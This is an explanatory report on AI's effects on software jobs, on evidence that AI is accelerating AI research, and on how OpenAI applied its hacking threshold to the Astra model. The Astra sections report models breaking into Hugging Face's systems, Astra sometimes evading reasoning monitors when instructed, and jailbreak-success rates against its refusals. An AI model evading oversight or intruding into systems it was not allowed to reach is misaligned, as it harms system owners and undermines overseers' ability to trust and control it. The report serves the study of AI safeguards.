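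One would expect this if AI were replacing beginners, who tend to get small, well-defined tasks. But several other things were changing around the time of the peak. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The US central bank raised interest rates from near zero to over 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, making it more expensive to fund growth. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting programmers' salaries in the year they paid them. Companies that need to save money often start by hiring fewer beginners, whether or not they use AI.

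Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out explanations such as interest rates by comparing jobs within the same company. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still showed a relative decline of 13%, and the pattern didn't depend on computer jobs alone. Interest rates that affect a whole company can't easily explain that decline, but they could explain part of the larger fall among young programmers if companies treat software projects as easier to postpone than other work.

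By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found average effects on pay and hours close to zero in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official data. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an average can hide a drop in hiring among the youngest workers.

AI probably caused some of the fall in beginners' jobs by mid-2025, but how much is very uncertain. Both studies' data predate the coding agents of 2026. If AI was already replacing beginners in 2024 and 2025, even though it made some experienced developers slower, companies may have been acting on what they expected it to do soon.

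### More software or fewer programmers

Optimists argue that people will buy much more software if it gets cheaper, while pessimists argue that companies will get the same software from fewer people. The effect on employment depends on how much more software customers buy when the price falls. Suppose programmers become twice as productive and the price of software halves. If customers then buy twice as much, the number of programmers stays the same. If they buy 2.8 times as much, employment rises by about 40%, and if they buy only 1.4 times as much, it falls by about 30%.

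The Bun and GitHub projects support the optimists, since both companies bought a rewrite they would never have bought at the old price. Banks with ageing COBOL systems may have similar jobs waiting. But this backlog would not create lasting demand, because a bank needs to replace its old system only once. The barely useful code at METR also suggests that some of the new demand is for code people want only when it is almost free.

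Software prices won't necessarily fall as fast as AI prices. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If AI use makes up a tenth of a project's cost, that saves the customer at most 4% of the total. Most of the rest is people's time, so software can only get much cheaper if projects need fewer hours of human work.

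The optimists' argument that growing demand for software will protect programmers' jobs gets weaker as AI improves. If each program needs a tenth of the human hours it used to, people must buy ten times as much software to keep the same number of programmers employed. At a hundredth of the hours, they must buy a hundred times as much. Once AI can do the whole job, data centres can meet further demand without programmers. Growing demand could therefore protect programmers for several years and then stop doing so fairly suddenly.

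Data on total employment won't soon show whether coding agents expand demand for software or displace programmers, because a boom or a recession could hide either effect. Comparing companies in the same industry that adopted the agents at different times would be more informative. Demand is expanding if early adopters release more software with at least as many programmers as before, while AI is displacing workers if they release about the same amount with fewer people. Data on custom software prices would also help, since demand can't respond to savings that sellers keep as profit.

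The most useful evidence on why junior hiring fell would be whether it recovers where interest rates fall and tax rules become more generous again. In July 2025, Congress reversed the tax change for work done in the United States. If junior hiring stays low at companies that use agents heavily but recovers at similar companies that don't, interest rates and taxes can't be the main explanation. A lasting drop would cause trouble later for companies that still need experienced engineers to direct and check AI's work, because most of those engineers started out doing the small tasks that agents now do.

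## Effects on the speed of AI research

Faster programming lets most companies make more software or make it more cheaply. At an AI company, it can also help finish the next model sooner, which is why AI 2027 treats the superhuman coder as a turning point.

The argument that AI progress will keep accelerating has four premises. The first is that coding is a large part of AI research, and the second is that automating it therefore makes research faster overall. The third is that faster research produces AI that is better at research, including the parts that aren't coding. The fourth is that each gain speeds up research more than using up the easy ideas slows it down. People call this process recursive self-improvement or, in its extreme form, an intelligence explosion. If only the fourth premise is false, AI research still gets a boost, but the boost fades.

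### When only the coding gets faster

AI researchers also read, think, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. Suppose coding takes up a share *p* of the work, and AI makes it *a* times as fast and everything else *b* times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*p*/*a* + (1 − *p*)/*b*)

The table shows the results when coding is half the work.

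| Speed of coding | Speed of everything else | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 1.82 times |
| Instant | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.33 times |
| Instant | 2 times | 4 times |

Once coding is ten times as fast, further progress in coding hardly matters. Doubling the speed of everything else matters a great deal.

Researchers' mix of work changes, but the formula assumes it stays the same. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to one Anthropic researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more ideas. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best, but this can take five times as many chips as testing one.

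### Experiments need chips

If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing and a company's chips are already busy, even a perfect automated coder would do little to speed up research, because the additional experiments would have to wait for chips.

A milder assumption is that labour can partly replace computing. Researchers with more time can plan experiments better, try ideas on small models first and stop hopeless runs early. Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas formula. If the formula gives labour and computing equal weight, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing. Four times the labour then doubles output on the same chips, and a hundred times the labour raises it tenfold. Output has no ceiling, but each further doubling requires another fourfold increase in labour.

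Much of the disagreement about acceleration is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth and how well AI can choose experiments. The choice of experiments matters because a company short of chips gains a lot from not wasting them.

### Research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, the skill of designing experiments and interpreting their results. The model being tested only describes experiments, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports back. This largely separates taste from coding ability. The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and each run may use up to 40 hours on one high-end GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

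A model scores higher the less computing it needs to match an expert's result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and have doubled every three months since.

This weakens the objection that chips limit research, because a model that needs fewer GPU hours per result gets more research out of the same chips. The recent surge has mostly been in how quickly models reach a given result. The quality of their final results has improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration.

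The tasks also suit AI because each gives a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the older Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The human experts had not worked under this restriction, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

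None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and none of the human submissions did either. The tasks probably reward combining known methods skilfully, so they can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing new ones.

TasteVal does not test the choice of which problems are worth solving, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on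 concrete approaches. Both benchmarks treat human choices as correct, so a model with unusual but excellent ideas would score badly on them.

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, a forecaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year.

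The ratings behind this striking growth came from Anthropic's own models, and a company will naturally hand over the easiest work first. The share of research led by AI also doesn't measure speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

### Harder ideas

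Even fully automated research might not accelerate for long, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one needs 50% more work than the one before. If each improvement makes research 60% faster, the second takes 11.25 months and the third about 10.5. If each makes research only 40% faster, the second takes 12.9 months and the third 13.8. So a modest difference in how much each improvement speeds up research can determine whether progress accelerates or slows down.

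Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a general condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the product of these terms is 0.6, a 10% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 6% improvement, then 3.6%, and the total levels off at 25%. If the product is 1.2, the 10% improvement leads to a further 12%, then 14.4%, and each round is bigger than the last.

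The middle term is the hardest to estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence about it. Given their estimates of the other terms, a self-sustaining acceleration would require AI to add about 15% to research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate the actual gain at about 9%, or 60% of the required amount.

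That estimate leaves out improvements in research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, at the rate they measured, each ECI point also makes experimental computing about 15% more productive. In a fully automated laboratory, this would sustain acceleration across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it would do so only in the upper half of the range, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending. So an automated coder that still needed many human researchers might speed up research considerably without starting an intelligence explosion.

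Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, replacing Daniel Kokotajlo's August assumption about research taste. The probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these calculations naive extrapolations because the calculations assume that small tasks on one GPU show the rate of improvement in research that uses enormous clusters.

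### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best outside attempt so far to measure whether AI research is already accelerating. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

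The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the ECI, which led the AI 2027 forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after it. Including the newer unreleased models makes a lasting change look more likely.

The confidence interval around the 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

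Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion may not extend to work that is harder to score.

A doubling of the pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on its index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Evidently, a new training method can speed up progress this much without automated researchers.

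METR considered causes besides training compute, and thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its guess of 80% for AI's share applies only to October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

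METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a large part of the text, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

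The redactions cover the most disputable part of the argument for acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding would be a strong reply to the objection about chips if outsiders could see the analysis. Instead, they have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

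METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and was unusually frank about the process. It reported that Anthropic had withdrawn from a planned check of how the company divides computing between safety and capabilities. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

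Ajeya Cotra considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and find better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it has to be three times as fast for the overall pace of improvement to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's estimates and uses a range of two to three times.

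Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. Under the square-root rule, making research two to three times as productive on the same chips takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, the uplift in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now have about ten times their former effective labour, as if each had ten days to work for every day that passes.

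Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on an internal survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had doubted even an earlier claim of fourfold productivity.

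Cotra's calculation can also start from an estimate of productivity. Thomas Kwa's best guess for the second quarter was that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers 2.5 times as productive. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, and if algorithms contribute half of progress, total progress is only 1.3 times as fast. That is the low end of METR's plausible range. Kwa's figure leaves out other kinds of AI help, and Anthropic's models have improved since, so the two estimates can both be right. But a reader who trusts Kwa's estimate more than the polls has reason to expect an acceleration somewhat below two.

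### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between somewhat below two and two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, uses a factor of two in its threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". In Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

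Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

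In its prospectus in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days later, Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy that the company had already met it.

The policy's wording favours Cotra, because it counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and its second condition requires only a plausible link to AI. One reason for doubt is that the policy compares the present with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compared it with a whole period that may have included an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. The 1.9 figure would be lower against a faster baseline. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so no available measurement can show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold of two, which leaves the timing of any response largely to Anthropic's discretion.

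The policy's reference to acceleration before full automation is still an improvement. METR's review in May criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

### Faster and slower forecasts

Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

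AI's work in mathematics is good evidence that AI can produce deep new ideas. It is weaker evidence of how fast AI research will go, because testing an idea about how to train large models can take far more computing than checking a proof.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later forecast, with about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had argued in an essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), that past data can't show how much progress would come from adding researchers alone, because research effort and computing have grown together throughout the history of modern AI. If experiments are essential, millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips could achieve much less than their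 number suggests. Erdil also argued that AI had advanced much faster at reasoning than at things people do easily, such as acting coherently over long periods, and that full automation requires those abilities too.

The events of 2026 have weakened the second argument more than the first. AI agents now finish software tasks that take people days, which few would have predicted from the models of early 2025. But the objection about computing is hard to dismiss while the evidence on bottlenecks is secret. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that only more chips can speed up progress. It doesn't show how far researchers can get before experiments hold them back, since under the square-root rule a company can double its pace and still find the next doubling far harder to achieve.

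Erdil's forecast also allows for faster progress than the date of 2040 suggests. A one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is high for an event of that importance, and full automation is a more demanding milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. Repeating METR's measurement in a year would be the clearest test of the disagreement. If AI makes researchers several times more productive again but models still improve at only about twice the old rate, experiments are probably the bottleneck. If the pace of improvement has doubled again with the same growth in computing, Erdil's main objection will be much harder to defend.

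## Hacking thresholds set by AI developers and governments

The main thresholds for hacking describe in words what a dangerous model could do, unlike Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which contains a number. Someone therefore has to judge whether a real model fits the description. OpenAI had to make that judgement about Astra in August 2026, and its decisions are the best evidence so far of how such a threshold works in practice.

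### Help for attackers or independent action

A hacking threshold can measure how much a model helps a human attacker or how much it can do without one. A threshold that requires independent action would miss the danger from a model that cannot carry out an attack alone but could make thousands of mediocre criminals more effective by answering their questions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking, High and Critical, and defines both mainly by what a model can automate.

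| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develop working zero-day exploits without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks from a general goal |
| Targets | "Reasonably hardened" ones, for whole operations | Many hardened, critical systems for the exploits, and hardened targets for the attacks |
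| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which must cover development as well as release |

OpenAI rates an ability High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Both levels concern very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

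OpenAI's High and Critical levels are closer together than the table suggests. In a post about strengthening cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first ability already sounds a lot like Critical, while the second measures help to people. The levels differ mainly in how many systems the model can break into and whether it needs a person's help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also warned that AI might strengthen human hackers enormously before it automated their work.

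Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists hacking under misuse, so its cyber level concerns what people could do with a model. A separate part covers misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. For misuse, the framework provides for security measures and limits on deployment. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but they have no fixed relation to OpenAI's Critical threshold. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the framework to add Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind also applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

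Anthropic's treatment of hacking ability is most visible in how it releases models. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* reports that Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to critical industry partners. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, passes security work to a weaker model. Both measures limit what human attackers can get from the models. AISI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but OpenAI rated it no higher than High. Without a common threshold, companies can make different decisions based on similar test results.

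Governments have so far left the exact levels to the companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of cyber offence, including help for human attackers, automated attacks, and attacks on critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, is narrower. It counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk if a model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A criminal who closely directs a model through an attack seems to fall outside that clause. But the law's financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's.

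California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish a framework each year on how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks (Aesop Academy, 2026). OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both the Californian and the European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says that this framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The law therefore focuses more on making companies explain their thresholds than on setting them.

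### The wording of Critical

A model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of "all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a complete attack on hardened targets using "novel strategies".

"Many" could mean a large number or a large share. A model that can break into 5% of 10,000 hardened systems can break into 500 of them, which is surely many. But someone who tested it on 20 systems would see only one success on average, and might conclude that the model was far below the threshold.

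"Hardened" has no agreed meaning either. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser, while the security company Irregular, which also tested it, observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. They can both be right if they have different standards for hardening. The phrase "all severity levels" is odder because, read literally, it requires the model to find minor flaws as well as serious ones, though only the serious ones could plausibly lead to catastrophe.

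In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI restated the first condition in plainer language, as exploiting flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This requirement is weaker than the original, because a hacker who checks on a model once a day and redirects it is intervening but not guiding each step. The restatement also drops the word "critical", so a web browser fits it more easily than it fits the framework's wording.

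How hard the second condition is to meet depends heavily on what "novel" means. The framework's examples of novel operations include those that use new zero-days (previously unknown flaws). If one new zero-day makes a whole strategy novel, the condition requires little more than successful attacks on hardened targets using such flaws. If the plan itself has to be new, most human professionals would never meet it.

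None of this wording explicitly requires the model to outperform humans. Human specialists were breaking into fully updated browsers long before Astra, so one such exploit does not show that a model is superhuman. Very few individuals could do this for browsers, phones, databases and industrial equipment alike, but a large intelligence agency can employ a specialist in each. A model at the Critical threshold can probably hack a wider range of systems than any individual, but may be no better than the best organisations.

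The definition also has no limit on time or cost. A model that needed a year and $10 million for each exploit would qualify if it worked alone. A model that found flaws a hundred times as fast as the best expert, but needed a person to choose where to look, would be superhuman in an important sense and still not meet the first condition. So Critical neither implies superhuman ability nor follows from it. This fits OpenAI's main worry, that one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe. A model that can replace an expert team is dangerous for that reason, even if the team would have done the work slightly better.

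### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

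ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI used, measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. The 41 flaws come from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the official fix, and a grader checks which of 16 milestones it reaches, the last of which is running arbitrary code. The score combines five attempts at each flaw, and a single complete success earns full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

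A model can get a perfect score on ExploitBench without exploiting the flaws reliably. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on half its attempts at each flaw has a 97% chance of exploiting a given flaw at least once in five attempts, and about a 27% chance of doing so for all 41. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. Most importantly, ExploitBench supplies the flaws, so it doesn't test whether a model can discover zero-days.

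OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra produced full exploits at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also found and used two zero-days. Memorization can't easily explain these results, but they all concern one piece of software.

The expert-led assessments are closer to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find a way in. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not contribute ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 additional agents. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took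 another 12 hours. In a second assessment, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

The request to adapt the browser exploit was, strictly speaking, a human intervention, but it hardly weakens the result because it corrected a fault in the test and gave Astra no help with the solution. The assessments are weaker evidence about speed, because OpenAI does not describe any human team attempting the same two targets.

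Two targets are also few for a claim about "many" systems. An internal test called Sandbox Bench adds some breadth, with 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, but on none in the hardest group.

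On this evidence, OpenAI's rating seems right under the first condition, provided that "many" means several important kinds of software and "hardened" does not mean hardened as far as possible. The published successes involved general-purpose products, such as browsers and operating systems, rather than specialized ones, such as power station controllers. But power companies also use the general-purpose products, so these successes are still relevant to their security.

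### Delays, restricted access and release

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice OpenAI stopped some of the work. On 7 August it paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many of Astra's workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had also paused other training for two weeks after an incident in July in which its models, though not Astra, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

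The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. If it flagged a serious violation, staff were supposed to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

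Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from 7 August, the continuing work on Astra is hard to reconcile with a halt, unless OpenAI had by then specified what a Critical standard required. If it applied only from 1 September, OpenAI could argue that the safeguards were already in place. The second reading favours developers, because it lets them finish building safeguards before they announce the rating. The framework's text better supports the first reading, since it requires extra protection for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as for those that have.

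The public received a restricted version of Astra. OpenAI first offered advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to follow with a programme for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue. When asked to create an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, the public version completed 2.4% of tasks, and the version for approved defenders completed 92%. Defenders often need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

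Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its security rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters that check conversations as they happen, and it can ban accounts. Four outside companies found no serious way around the combined protections, but OpenAI's own automated search found some new ones, which the company then worked to block.

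The safeguards against Astra acting on its own are harder to assess. They rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. It could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may be less likely to misbehave but harder to catch if it does.

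### Objections to self-set thresholds

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and approved the release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the members and can reject their advice or decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes. Google DeepMind faces a similar complaint. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

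OpenAI gave its own flagship model the highest rating, though it could easily have avoided doing so by stretching the meaning of "many" or "hardened". The rating brought delays, extra computing costs and a less useful product. This is real evidence of good faith. However, the most commercially important decision was whether the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI announced that they were when it announced the rating.

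Outside testers help, but Irregular and the four companies that tested the safeguards worked with OpenAI's cooperation, and none of them could veto the release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which is much weaker than submitting to it. OpenAI has since called for stronger public institutions that evaluate models before release, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and backed mandatory national rules based on capability, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A public evaluator with the power to delay a release would answer the objection far better than any internal committee, because it would not lose sales by delaying one.

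A model can also reach a threshold before anyone has built the safeguards. The 2025 framework set no detailed standard for Critical, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. Yet on 18 August, when Astra was already close to the threshold or past it, the company was still promising a revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

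The usual reply is to begin preparing at an earlier warning level. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are to start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and the company says it had planned for each new model as though it might be High. How early the warning must come depends on the pace of progress. If safeguards take six months to build, and the length of security tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, then the warning has to come when models can handle tasks about 41% as long as those at the threshold. Newer models have exceeded AISI's trend, so even that could be too late. A warning level set this low will sometimes lead to expensive preparations for a danger that arrives later than expected, but preparing too late is worse.

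Thresholds with fixed wording also become outdated. As defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, a system that counted as hardened in 2025 may look poorly protected in 2027, so an unchanged model could move from one side of the threshold to the other. Tests become outdated even faster. OpenAI retired its main tests for High because models had nearly mastered them.

Companies can revise their frameworks, and Google DeepMind published four versions of its own in just under two years. But a company could also weaken a threshold just before its next model reaches it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is making the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions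 are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first. A stronger rule would apply the old threshold to any model already in training when the company changes it.

OpenAI now has another reason to revise its framework, because the framework has no hacking level above Critical. A successor to Astra that could break into ten times as many systems would receive the same rating, so reaching Critical would no longer give the company any new warning.

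## How hacking ability is measured

OpenAI judged Astra against a threshold described in words, so the rating depended on which tests OpenAI treated as evidence. Hacking tests range from puzzles that take minutes to attacks on up-to-date phones and databases. More realistic tests cost more to build, and their results are harder to compare. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says testers began with multiple-choice questions and then borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions, which were harder but often unrealistic.

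### Capture-the-flag tasks

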